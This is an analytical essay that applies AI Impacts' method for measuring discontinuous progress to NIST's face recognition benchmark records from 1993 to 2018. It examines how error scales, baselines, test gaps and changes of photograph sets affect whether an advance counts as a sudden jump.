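# What long benchmark records reveal about sudden jumps in machine capability

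## What counts as a sudden jump, and how it is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare machines with one another and with earlier machines, and a few benchmarks have run in comparable form for decades. The United States government began testing face recognition programs in 1993, and the records for speech transcription and computer chess are also long. Such records show whether machine abilities have grown steadily, at a changing pace, or all at once.

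Whether an ability grows smoothly or jumps matters most when it could do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. If a dangerous ability grows smoothly, people who test each new AI system will see its scores approach the level that worries them and have time to prepare. If it goes from negligible to expert between one system and the next, regular testing may give no warning. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of abrupt advances across the history of technology, argues that advanced AI is more likely to come early, surprise people and shift power if it arrives in a large jump, and that research should in that case focus on preparation and warning rather than on projecting present trends. The likelihood of such a jump is part of a longer dispute over whether AI "takeoff" will be fast or slow.

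Almost any advance looks sudden to somebody, so a jump needs a numerical definition. The baseline rate is the rate of progress before a new result. A jump is a single result that adds at least ten years' worth of progress at the baseline rate. A change of pace is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress across several results.

Land speed records show a change of pace without a jump. Around the time jet-propelled vehicles arrived, the yearly increase in the record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour. Yet AI Impacts found no jump worth ten years of progress on the straight-line trend through all the records, because the new records followed each other so closely. Superconductors (materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough) show both a jump and a change of pace. A material discovered in 1987 raised the highest working temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and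 the yearly gain then went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. A change of pace gives people much more warning than a jump does, because they have several results to react to.

### Misses, false matches and the threshold

Face recognition has the longest government record, but its scores need explaining because every program makes two kinds of error. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now runs the tests, explains them in *A Tale of Two Errors* using the example of a phone. The program turns each image into a template, a mathematical representation of the face, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the phone unlocks. Strangers can open the phone if the threshold is too low, and the owner struggles to open it if the threshold is too high.

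The miss rate is the share of true matches that the system fails to find. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. Suppose a tester has 1,000 true pairs of photographs, which each show one person twice, and 100,000 false pairs, which each show two different people. At a threshold of 60, the program accepts 990 true pairs and 100 false pairs, which gives a miss rate of 1% and a false match rate of 0.1%. When the tester raises the threshold to 80, the program accepts 950 true pairs and one false pair. The miss rate rises to 5% and the false match rate drops to 0.001%, although the program has not changed.

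Real programs behave the same way. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, reported that one program, yitu-003, missed 0.03% of true matches among visa photographs at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 0.26% at 1 in a million. Someone who compared one year's miss rate at the looser setting with the next year's at the stricter one would think the technology had become almost nine times worse. Miss rates are therefore comparable only at the same false match rate. Even a well-chosen rate can stop being useful. In a 2025 talk, the developer ROC proposed moving to 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million, and a benchmark that makes this change in effect starts a new series.

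The examples so far concern verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Identification means searching a database for the person in a photograph, and it needs a much stricter threshold because each search has millions of chances to produce a false match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covered searches among 12 million people and 26.1 million photographs. To keep false alarms to about 1 search in 400 at that scale, a program that compares photographs one by one can make only about one false match in 10 billion comparisons. Miss rates for face search depend heavily on the test conditions, so a rate quoted without them is hard to interpret. When the testers allowed a false alarm in just 1 search in 1,000, the most accurate program missed 7.9% of the people it should have found. With no threshold, and a human reviewer looking at the top candidate,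 another program from the same developer missed 0.14%.

### Years of progress

AI Impacts expresses the size of an advance in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts from the record values, meaning the best result known at each date. A record can improve much less than an individual competitor does. Between June and October 2018, the developer NEC cut its miss rate in NIST's search test from 3.20% to 0.31%, roughly a tenfold improvement. But a Microsoft program had already reached 0.45% in June, so the record fell by just under a third.

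The next step is to decide what the trend was before each new result, which requires at least two earlier values. AI Impacts treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, picks the stretch of history that seems relevant, and takes the average rate of change between the first and last values in it. This is simpler than fitting a line through all the points, but one odd score at either end can shift the baseline.

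The researchers then divide the new progress by the baseline rate and subtract the years that actually passed. In their example, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new development raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the result came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a result more than ten years early a discontinuity, and one more than a hundred years early a large discontinuity. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when a researcher judges that the result clearly departed from an established trend, because noisy or sparse records produce outliers anyway.

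For error rates the usual choice is a trend that is straight in log error, the logarithm of the error rate. Equal steps on this scale are equal percentage cuts in error. The calculation becomes:

years of progress = ln(old error / new error) / yearly rate

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the yearly rate is ln(first error / last error) for the earlier stretch, divided by its length in years. If the best error rate fell from 8% to 4% in seven years, the yearly rate is ln 2 / 7, or 0.099. If a new system then reaches 1% a year later, the formula gives ln 4 / 0.099, or 14 years, because the error has halved twice and each halving used to take seven years. Subtracting the one year that passed leaves 13 years, so this is a jump.

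When past progress has been slow, a small improvement can count as a large jump. In a field that cuts its errors by 1% a year, ten years of progress is a cut of less than 10%, while in a field that halves its errors every year it is a thousandfold cut. A "ten-year jump" may therefore be trivial on one benchmark and astonishing on another, so the raw figures should always appear beside the years. The method can also miss changes that anyone living through them would call sudden. AI Impacts points out that, because the method subtracts expected progress, it records no discontinuity if nothing happens for a century and then a century's expected progress arrives at once.

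Whether a change counts as a jump can also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 when measured against linear or exponential growth. AI Impacts found no jumps in the same ships when it measured them against a hyperbola, a curve that steepens without limit as it nears a certain date.

### One series on three scales

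The choice of scale raises the same difficulty, which comes up constantly with benchmarks. Suppose a test is run once a year, and the best error rates are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and then 0.1%. Whether the last result is a jump depends on whether the errors are expressed as plain percentages or as log odds, the natural logarithm of errors divided by successes. In log odds, an error rate of 20% becomes ln(20/80).

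| Scale | Yearly rate over the first five tests | Size of the last step | Years of progress | After subtracting one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 10 points | 9.9 points | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Log error | 0.40 | 4.61 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Log odds | 0.55 | 4.71 | 8.6 | 7.6 |

The series is a nearly perfect straight line when plotted as raw error. Its last step counts as a jump in log error but falls just short of the cut-off in log odds, though it is still large. The two logarithmic scales give similar values for the last step because they converge when errors are rare, but their baselines differ because those come from years when errors were common.

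Real results shift in the same way, though less dramatically. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examined the neural network that won the 2012 round of ImageNet, a yearly image-labelling contest. Its result equalled 3 years of progress on raw error, 4 on log error and 6 on the reciprocal of the error rate. None of these counts as a jump, but the trend was based on only two earlier contests, too few to show its shape.

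The best scale depends on the purpose. Raw error suits questions about consequences, which grow in proportion to the number of mistakes. If the miss rate at a security gate doubles, twice as many legitimate users are delayed. This is why NIST (2019) reports misses rather than hits, since the doubling is easy to overlook when it appears as a fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97%. Log error is better for judging technical progress once errors are fairly rare. Cutting error from 50% to 49% is probably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, as AI Impacts argues, although each removes one percentage point.

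Log odds works better than log error on tests where machines start near zero, which is where one would hope to catch a dangerous skill. Suppose successive yearly systems pass 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% of the items. Measured by log error, the last result counts as 11 years of progress at the earlier pace. Measured by log odds, it counts as slightly less than one year, in line with the trend. The success rate had been rising about tenfold a year, but the error rate hardly moved while nearly every attempt failed. Those early successes may matter a good deal, because an attacker who can make a thousand independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of working, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The scoring rule can also hide early progress, as when a test gives no credit unless every step of an answer is right, which has been a prominent problem with language models.

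At the other end of the range, logarithmic scales reach the error floor, which is the error rate left by mislabelled or unusable test items. Scores cannot meaningfully improve below it. NIST staff looked through 600 pairs of police photographs that one or both of two leading programs had failed to match. About 15% of the pairs showed two different people, and about 30% included a picture of a tattoo of a face. No program could get these right, so the measured miss rate could not go below about 0.18%. The best program at the time scored 0.31% in one of the large searches, and 0.13% after NIST removed the known unsuitable images.

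A floor of that size can erase a jump. If 0.2% of the items in the invented test had wrong labels, the last system's measured error rate would have been about 0.3% instead of 0.1%, and its 11 years of progress on log error would have shrunk to less than nine. Better labels can also create a false jump. Grother and colleagues noted that miss rates fell substantially when NIST moved its verification test to a better-labelled set of police photographs in 2019, although the programs had not improved.

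### What happens between two tests

A test gap is the time between two measurements, and nobody observes how progress unfolds during it. Suppose a benchmark records an error rate of 20% and, a year later, 18%. The baseline rate is ln(20/18), or 0.105 a year. Then researchers find a better method, after which the error halves every year, to 9%, 4.5%, 2.25%, 1.13% and 0.56%.

With a test every year, the 9% result counts as 6.6 years of progress, or 5.6 after subtracting the year that passed. Each later result counts for less than two years, because the baseline rises as the new scores enter it. The record shows a change of pace but no jump. If the testers instead skip four years, so that 0.56% directly follows 18%, the formula gives 33 years of progress in five, a jump of 28 years, even though the improvements are the same. Subtracting the elapsed time does not help much, because it removes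 only the progress expected at the old, slow rate.

AI Impacts dates progress to when someone observed it, so an advance made at an unknown time between 2010 and 2015 appears in 2015. Its count of books produced in Western Europe has one value for every fifty or a hundred years, and several of these values count as jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives these jumps little weight, because a noisy series with points a century apart will sometimes have a point that is a century ahead of any curve.

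A historian can discount such jumps, but they still matter to someone who relies on tests for warning. A tester who looks every five years sees results go from 18% to 0.56% with nothing in between, however smooth the progress was. The remedy is to test more often. NIST's big face search tests of 2010, 2013 and 2018 were three and five years apart, but it now runs its face evaluations continuously and lets each developer submit a new program every four months.

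## Checking a claimed identity by face, 1993 to 2010

The oldest part of the government's face recognition record covers verification, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph. *Report on the Evaluation of 2D Still-Image Face Recognition Algorithms* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) gives five verification results, all at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Leading programs missed 79% of true matches in 1993, 54% in 1997, 20% in 2002, 2.6% in 2006 and 0.3% in 2010. The last three figures are much easier to compare than the first two because they come from the same set of photographs.

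### Tests on unseen photographs

In the early 1990s researchers mostly tested their programs on small collections of faces. Papers commonly reported more than 95% correct answers on fewer than 50 people, and few groups used the same photographs, so nobody could tell whose program was better. To address this, the US Defense Department's counterdrug technology office began sponsoring the Face Recognition Technology program, or FERET, in September 1993. *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team photographed 1,199 people over three years and collected 14,126 images. The team gave researchers about a third of the image sets to work with and withheld the rest for testing.

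A developer who can see the test photographs can adjust a program until it handles those faces well. Its score then overstates how well it would recognise other faces, and scores may rise over the years because of better tuning instead of better recognition. The FERET tests only partly prevented this, because they mixed released and withheld photographs. From 2002 the organisers used only photographs they had never released.

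Research groups took the three FERET tests in August 1994, March 1995 and September 1996, and some took the third in March 1997. An organiser supervised the third test at each group's site and allowed three days for it. The organiser gave the image files random names so that no program could match people by file name.

The Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2002 (FRVT 2002) was far larger. Its main test used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applicants (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003, *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*). NIST ran FRVT 2002 with the defence research agency DARPA, the counterdrug office and a Navy centre, and ten firms took part under supervision at a naval base in Virginia. To protect the applicants' privacy, the organisers printed only lookalike pictures in their report.

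For the next round, FRVT 2006, 22 organisations from 10 countries sent finished programs to NIST, which ran them on its own computers without an internet connection. The test, reported by Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*, used 108,000 of the visa photographs, showing 36,000 people, and added two new sets of much sharper pictures. The Multiple-Biometric Evaluation of 2010 (MBE 2010) tested programs from seven firms and three universities. NIST ran its first true database searches and repeated the verification test on the visa photographs exactly as before.

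By then the photographs were about ten years old and poor by current standards. NIST kept using them because they offered a direct way to track progress (Quinn, 2010, *MBE Still Face Track*). But a test that is too easy or too hard cannot separate good programs from bad ones, which *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) calls a "three bears problem". As programs improve, testers have to find harder photographs, and every change of photographs interrupts the record.

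### The pace on three scales

The yearly rates between the five results depend heavily on how one expresses the errors.

| Period | Miss rate | Photographs | Raw error, points a year | Log error, yearly rate | Log odds, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1997 | 79% to 54% | FERET | 6.3 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 1997–2002 | 54% to 20% | FERET, then visa | 6.8 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 2002–2006 | 20% to 2.6% | visa | 4.4 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
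| 2006–2010 | 2.6% to 0.3% | visa | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Measured by raw error, progress almost stopped after 2006 because few errors remained. Measured by log error, it sped up more than fivefold, as programs went from cutting their misses by about 9% a year in the mid-1990s to about 40% a year after 2002. Measured by log odds, the pace was steady until 2002, then nearly doubled and held steady at the new rate.

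The two logarithmic scales give different rates for the 1990s because errors were still common. Between 1993 and 1997 the miss rate fell by only a third, while the share of true matches that the programs found more than doubled, from 21% to 46%. Only the log-odds scale reflects the second change, so its rate for the period is about three times as high.

Log odds is therefore the fairer scale here. On that scale, the pace of improvement in face verification changed by a factor of about two. Log error alone would make the change look much larger. Grother and colleagues call the whole improvement "roughly three orders-of-magnitude", which is generous, since a fall from 79% to 0.3% is a factor of about 260.

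### The better-known figure for 2006

Newspapers and magazines reported a different result for 2006. Government Executive's *Picture This* (2007) put the error rate of some systems at 1%, down from 20% four years earlier. It wrongly described these errors as innocent people flagged as security risks, when they were true matches that the programs missed. Live Science's *Feds* reported a 20-fold improvement in five years. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007) also plotted the 1% figure as the successor to the 20% of 2002.

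It came from new photographs of 336 people at the University of Notre Dame. A six-megapixel camera had recorded their faces with about 400 pixels between the eyes, while the visa photographs had about 75 and were heavily compressed. The Notre Dame pictures of any one person were taken at most eight months apart, compared with up to three years for the visa pictures. This matters because the 2002 test had found that the top systems lost about five percentage points of accuracy for each year between photographs.

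Even an old program makes fewer errors on better photographs. Phillips and colleagues ran one simple older method on all the sets for comparison, and it missed 80% of true matches among the visa photographs but only 39% among the Notre Dame ones. A program by the firm Neven Vision had the best result on the Notre Dame photographs, with a median miss rate of 0.8%, but missed about 5% on the visa photographs.

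Toshiba had the best program on the visa set, with a miss rate of 2.6%, compared with 20% in 2002. Because the photographs were the same, Phillips and colleagues credit this 7.7-fold improvement to better algorithms. They put the full improvement at 20-fold or more and attribute the rest to sharper images and more consistent lighting. On a log scale, algorithms account for about two-thirds of a 20-fold gain. This split is approximate because developers designed some of the new methods for large, sharp photographs, while Toshiba designed its program for small ones.

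The organisers had asked in advance for a tenfold improvement. From May 2004 to March 2006 NIST ran the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, which gave developers a large collection of photographs and a target miss rate of 2% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, on front-facing pictures in controlled light. Jonathon Phillips, who managed the tests, called the challenge "the homework" and the evaluation "the exam" in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007). Four programs met the target on the Notre Dame photographs. None met it on the visa photographs, though Toshiba came close.

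At the average pace of 1993 to 2002, measured in log error, a tenfold cut in misses would have taken 15 years. The organisers asked for it within about four years of the 2002 test and nearly got it on unchanged photographs. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since organisers may set one without expecting anyone to reach it. Still, they had considered such a rapid gain possible and were prepared for it.

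Programs also improved quickly at matching faces photographed in uncontrolled light. In January 2005, the best developer in the Grand Challenge reported a miss rate of 24% on such pictures. A year later, developers submitted programs that missed 11% to 13% on photographs the developers had never seen. The comparison is rough because the test sets differed, but using unseen photographs would normally raise the later miss rate.

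### Whether any result was a jump

Measured against the ten-year cut-off for a jump, the 2006 result on the visa photographs is a close call. The miss rate had fallen from 79% to 20% in nine years, a rate of 0.153 a year in log error. The further fall to 2.6% is worth 13.4 years at that rate, and four years had passed, so the result came 9.4 years early. The same calculation for the other results, each time with the average rate since 1993 as the baseline, gives:

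| Result | Years early, log error | Years early, log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, visa photographs (20%) | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| 2006, visa photographs (2.6%) | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 2006, Notre Dame photographs (1%) | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| 2010, visa photographs (0.3%) | 4.2 | 1.7 |

Only the 1% figure qualifies as a jump, and only when error is measured on a log scale. The same year's result on unchanged photographs falls just short, so the 1% figure would not have qualified without better cameras and easier conditions.

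The 9.4-year figure for the visa result is also imprecise. The 2002 summary gives a miss rate of 18% for each of the two best firms and 21% for the third, so 20% appears to be a round figure for all three. If the starting point is 18%, the 2006 result is only 7.8 years early.

The earliest of the five figures is the weakest. Jackson reports that a single algorithm was "tested in 1993", but the FERET program held its first test in August 1994. Grother and colleagues explain that the 1993 figure is retrospective. It comes from eigenfaces, a method that Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland published in 1991 and that describes each face as a mixture of standard patterns. Researchers later ran their own version of it on FERET photographs under the rules of the 1996 test. Dating the result to 1991, when the method appeared, would make the baseline trend slower and put the 2006 visa result 12.3 years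 early in log error, so the change of date alone would make the visa result a jump.

The rate of improvement also depends on which version of eigenfaces starts the series. Phillips and colleagues used another version as a simple baseline in 2006. It missed 87% of true matches on the same FERET photographs where the earlier version missed 79%. Starting the series at 87% would raise the log-odds rate for 1993 to 1997 from 0.29 to 0.44 a year, and most of the later acceleration on that scale would disappear.

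Another difficulty is that someone had to supply the position of the eyes in every photograph for the 1993 program, whereas the University of Southern California program behind the 1997 figure found the face by itself. The later program therefore had the harder job, so the fall from 79% to 54% understates the progress between them. Later NIST papers date the 1997 result to September, but the 1998 FERET report places the university's trial in March 1997. The six-month difference hardly affects the rates of improvement.

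Between 1997 and 2002 the test photographs changed from FERET pictures to visa pictures. Phillips and colleagues argue that the two sets are comparable because both are low in resolution and the yardstick program did about equally badly on them, with miss rates of 87% on the FERET pictures and 80% on the visa pictures. But in log odds, the gap between those rates equals a third of the apparent progress between 1997 and 2002. Subtracting it lowers the yearly rate of progress for that period from 0.31 to 0.21. This correction assumes that the visa pictures were easier by the same amount for newer programs, which nobody tested.

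The change of photographs cannot by itself explain the faster pace after 2002, because the earlier and later paces were each measured on a single set, one for 1993 and 1997 and another for 2002 to 2010. But progress may be easier on one set than on the other, and the gap between 1997 and 2002 makes it unclear when the pace changed. A government test of five commercial systems in 2000 helps a little. Phillips and colleagues compare these systems with the FERET programs on photographs of the same person from different days. The best system named the right person first 63% of the time, up from 58% in 1997. The 2002 test found about half as many errors as similar experiments had two years earlier. Log error therefore fell by about 0.35 a year over those two years, compared with about 0.04 a year from 1997 to 2000.

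These experiments do not belong in the main series, because they used different photographs and the comparison with 1997 tested identification rather than verification. But they suggest that progress had begun to speed up before the 2002 test and kept speeding up afterwards. With more frequent tests, the baseline before 2006 would probably have been higher and the 2006 result less surprising. The evidence favours a change of pace over several years, with no clear jump.

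All five figures also describe a leading program, and an ordinary buyer would have seen worse results. In 2006 the next four programs after Toshiba's missed about 5% of the visa matches, roughly twice as many as Toshiba's did. In 2010 the highest miss rate on visa photographs was about 100 times the lowest. Even the best program that year missed 3.8% on police photographs, where people often turn their heads or stand in bad light. A buyer with such photographs would have found the 2010 technology slightly less accurate than the 2006 visa result suggested.

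### Programs and people

The 2006 test was the first in the series to test people as well as programs. Phillips and colleagues showed 80 pairs of faces to 26 undergraduates at the University of Texas at Dallas. Half the pairs showed the same person, and each pair had one photograph taken in controlled light and one in uncontrolled light. The students saw each pair for two seconds, since earlier work had found that more time did not improve accuracy. They then rated on a five-point scale how sure they were that the faces belonged to the same person. Seven programs judged the same pairs.

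A program from Tsinghua University did better than the students, and two others did about as well at every threshold compared. At a false match rate of 5%, the strictest for which the students' ratings gave a result, six of the seven programs matched or beat the students. NIST's 2007 report concluded that the best algorithms were more accurate than humans. The later journal article restricted this conclusion to unfamiliar faces, since the students did not know the people pictured. People are much better at recognising faces they know.

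The choice of pairs also limits the conclusion. The researchers used only moderately difficult pairs, which three to five of eight programs had judged wrongly. They left out pairs that every program got right or every program got wrong, so the experiment could not show whether people would have solved the cases that no program could. In his later slides, *Next Challenge*, Phillips judged programs better than untrained people on police or studio-type photographs. He judged people better where they could use clues outside the face, and listed trained professionals and forensic examiners as standards that programs had still to reach.

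The students' false match rate was also 1 in 20, which is 50 times the 1 in 1,000 that NIST used to track the programs, and no earlier test in the series had included people. The record therefore does not show when programs first matched untrained observers.

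## Searching millions of faces, 2010 to 2018

When police search a database for an unknown suspect, a face recognition program returns a list of the people who look most similar, with the best match first. In NIST's 2010 test, the programs looked for each face among 1.6 million people in police records. NIST ran searches of the same size in October 2013 and in 2018.

The usual score is the top-rank miss rate, the share of searches in which the right person is in the database but does not come first on the list. Progress was slow at first. Between the 2010 and 2013 tests, the leading developer, NEC, cut its misses by about 30%, and the other developers who took both tests cut theirs by about 10%. Then the best miss rate fell from 4.1% in October 2013 to 0.23% in June 2018. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) called this "a revolution rather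 than the evolution" of the earlier years.

### The same searches five years later

Eight developers entered the 2010 searches. Sixteen organisations entered the next round, which Grother and Ngan reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* (2014). In 2018 about 40 developers submitted 127 programs. NIST rebuilt the 2013 set of photographs and repeated the main experiment exactly, so better cameras cannot explain any of the gain, although they partly explained the best-known verification result of 2006.

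The experiment included 50,000 searches for people who were in the database. In 2013 NEC's program failed to put the right person first in 2,043 of them. Microsoft's best program of 2018 put the right person first in 1,929 of those 2,043 searches.

By 2018 about 28 developers had beaten NEC's 2013 result, although NIST (2018) put the number at about 25 when it announced the findings. Their top-rank miss rates still ranged from 0.2% to 3.5%, and the weakest programs in the whole test missed about half the people they should have found.

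### What neural networks changed

Grother and colleagues credit the gains to deep convolutional neural networks, the type of program that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. In older face recognition programs, engineers largely decided what to measure, such as the texture of small patches of skin around the eyes and mouth. A convolutional network learns what to measure from labelled photographs. It passes many small filters over the image, and each later layer combines the patterns that the previous layer found. Training adjusts the filters until photographs of the same person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. If the training set shows each person at several ages, from several angles and in different light, the network learns to largely ignore these differences.

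The older programs missed people mainly because of age and poor photographs, so this addressed their chief weakness. A set of front-facing police photographs included a few side views by mistake, and Microsoft's 2018 programs recognised even many of those. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka later reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2020) that programs could match side views nearly as well as the programs of about 2010 had matched frontal ones.

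NIST could not directly confirm the cause because developers submit finished programs whose inner workings are trade secrets. It credited neural networks on the basis of discussions with the developers. This explanation is very likely, since every top program of 2018 used such networks. But the training sets also grew. Early research on face networks used many photographs of roughly 10,000 people, and later work used photographs of roughly 10 million. The developers also did not settle on a shared design. Among the more accurate programs, templates ranged from 256 bytes to more than 4,000.

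Convolutional networks already existed in 2013, although Patrick Grother, who led the tests, said in NIST's announcement that they "didn't exist five years ago". Their use throughout the face recognition industry was new. An observer who followed image recognition research could therefore have known about the method before it affected NIST's search results.

### One fall, three baselines

The fall from 4.1% to 0.23% is a drop of ln(4.1/0.23), or 2.88, in log error. NEC's earlier 30% cut was a drop of ln(1/0.7), or 0.357, over the roughly 3.4 years between May 2010, the submission deadline for the first test, and October 2013. That is a rate of 0.105 a year, at which the later fall would have taken 27 years instead of 4.7. Two other baseline rates give very different answers.

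| Baseline | Yearly rate, log error | Years of progress | After subtracting 4.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC's searches, 2010–2013 | 0.105 | 27 | 23 |
| Other developers' searches, 2010–2013 | 0.031 | 93 | 88 |
| Best verification results, 2002–2010 | 0.525 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

NEC's rate of improvement is the natural baseline under AI Impacts' method, which tracks the best result to date, because NEC had the most accurate program in both 2010 and 2013. But this baseline rests on only two tests. If progress was unusually slow between them, a return to the normal pace would look like a sudden jump.

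The other developers' rate comes from Neurotechnology, Cognitec and Morpho. Using it assumes that the leader would have slowed to the pace of the companies behind it, which there is no good reason to expect. The result is also very sensitive to rounding. Grother and colleagues describe these companies' improvement as 1.1-fold, which could mean anything from 1.05-fold (201 years of progress) to 1.15-fold (70 years). The dates matter less. Counting from February 2010, as NIST does, and using its rounded factors gives 31 years for NEC's baseline and 111 for the others'.

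Measured against the verification baseline, progress hardly accelerated. The best search programs cut their misses by an average of 46% a year after 2013, compared with about 41% a year for the best verification programs before 2010. This comparison relies on the assumptions that searching improves at the same percentage rate as one-to-one matching, and that 2002 to 2010 was more typical than 2010 to 2013.

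However, verification and identification rates are only loosely comparable. The right person must outscore 1.6 million strangers to come first in a search, while a true match in NIST's verification series only had to pass a threshold that 1 stranger in 1,000 also passed. The best programs of 2010 missed 0.3% of true matches when verifying visa photographs, but 5% when searching for a visa applicant among 1.8 million people.

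Log error adjusts for this difference in level, but error may still fall by different percentages in the two tasks. The photographs also differed, and the older methods may have kept improving on visa photographs while stalling on the harder police ones. The verification baseline is a useful warning that face recognition had improved this fast before, but NEC's rate is the better basis for judging the search results.

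### When false alarms count

The size of the gain also depends on the measure. A top-rank score suits a detective who will look at the candidates anyway, but not an agency that checks thousands of licence applications a day for duplicates, because most applicants will not be in the database under another name and staff cannot review a list for each one. The agency instead sets a threshold to limit false alarms, which are searches that return a candidate when the person is not in the database.

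| What counts as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 | Reduction | Years of progress at NEC's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not among the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold | 28 |
| Right person not first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold | 27 |
| Score below threshold, false alarm in 1 search in 10 | 4.8% | 0.4% | 12-fold | 24 |
| Score below threshold, false alarm in 1 search in 100 | 6.3% | 0.7% | 9-fold | 21 |
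| Score below threshold, false alarm in 1 search in 1,000 | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold | 17 |

The gain shrank as the limit on false alarms became stricter. About 19 developers had passed NEC's 2013 result with false alarms held to 1 search in 1,000, compared with 28 on the top-rank measure. An old or blurred photograph may resemble the right person more than anyone else in the database, yet score too low for the program to tell a true match from a chance lookalike. The new programs ranked people very well but were somewhat less reliable at detecting whether the top-ranked person was a match. Grother and colleagues suggest that published research had concentrated on top-rank scores.

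Even the smallest gain in the table came more than 12 years earlier than NEC's rate of progress would predict. At the verification baseline's rate, the same six-fold reduction would have taken 3.4 years. It took 4.7, so by that measure progress slowed.

The strictest setting may understate the improvement because of labelling errors. If one person appears in the police records under two identities, a program that correctly matches the two is scored as giving a false alarm. The testers then have to raise the threshold to stay within the limit on false alarms, and the program misses more true matches. Accurate programs are more likely to be affected than poor ones.

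NIST staff looked for such cases in a newer, larger set of police photographs. For each of two leading programs, they examined all 330 pairs behind the false alarms at the 1-in-1,000 setting. About 46% of the pairs showed the same person under two identities, about 20% clearly showed different people, and the staff could not tell for another 33%. NIST suspects that the 2013 set has the same fault, because programs did worse on it than on the newer set at the strictest settings, even though the newer photographs are generally harder.

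### Three figures for 2010

NIST's documents give at least three error rates for 2010, and the baseline depends on which one is used. Grother and colleagues' report on that year's test gave a best top-rank miss rate of 8% on police photographs and 5% on visa photographs. NIST's 2018 announcement gave failure rates of 5% for 2010, 4% for 2014 and 0.2% for 2018. The 2014 figure comes from the programs of October 2013. The 5% probably comes from the visa searches. If so, the announcement compared visa photographs for 2010 with police photographs for 2014.

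NIST's announcement of the 2013 results, *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve*, reports that one organisation reduced its error rate from 8.9% to 6.4%. This 28% cut matches the largest improvement among the four developers who took both tests, "almost 30 percent". NEC improved the most, so the organisation was almost certainly NEC.

| Change assumed for 2010–2013 | Yearly rate, log error | Later fall, years of progress | After subtracting 4.7 years |
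|---|---|---|---|
| 8% to 4.1% | 0.197 | 15 | 10 |
| 8.9% to 6.4% | 0.097 | 30 | 25 |
| 5% to 4.1% | 0.058 | 49 | 45 |

The fall from 8% to 4.1%, which would put the later result right at the ten-year cut-off, probably overstates the improvement, because the two percentages come from different mixtures of photographs. About 14% of the pictures in the police collection came from cheap webcams, and the 2010 searches included them. The 4.1% applies to ordinary police photographs. According to NIST, searches with webcam pictures failed about three times as often as searches with better ones. If 14% of the 2010 searches used webcam pictures and failed three times as often, the overall miss rate of 8% implies about 6.3% for ordinary photographs. A fall from 6.3% to 4.1% is a cut of about a third, close to the 30% that NIST reported for NEC.

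This calculation is rough. In 2010 the programs could also use all of a person's earlier photographs, which made the test easier and works in the other direction. Still, the calculation explains most of the conflict between the 8% and the reported improvement and supports using NEC's 30% as the baseline.

It is less clear what the 8.9% and 6.4% measure. The 6.4% is close to the 6.3% that NEC missed in 2013 with false alarms in 1 search in 100. But the 8.9% is hard to reconcile with the 2010 report, in which the best program missed 15% even though the setting was much looser, with one false candidate for every ten searches. It is closer to the 9% top-rank miss rate of one of NEC's 2010 programs. The baseline may therefore use a different measure from the later fall, so 27 years is best read as "a few decades".

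### Inside the test gap

No one repeated the police search between October 2013 and early 2018. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* reports NIST's tests of programs that sixteen companies submitted in December 2015, but the task was to find people in video footage, so the results do not belong in the same series. Research benchmarks give a better idea of when the improvement happened.

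The most popular face recognition benchmark was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people that the University of Massachusetts released in 2007. In its standard test, a program decides whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs shows the same person. *Tom-vs-Pete Classifiers and Identity-Preserving Alignment for Face Verification* (Berg and Belhumeur, 2012) reported an error rate of 6.7% without using a deep neural network. Late in 2013, *A Practical Transfer Learning Algorithm for Face Verification* (Cao, Wipf and colleagues) reported 3.7%, also without one.

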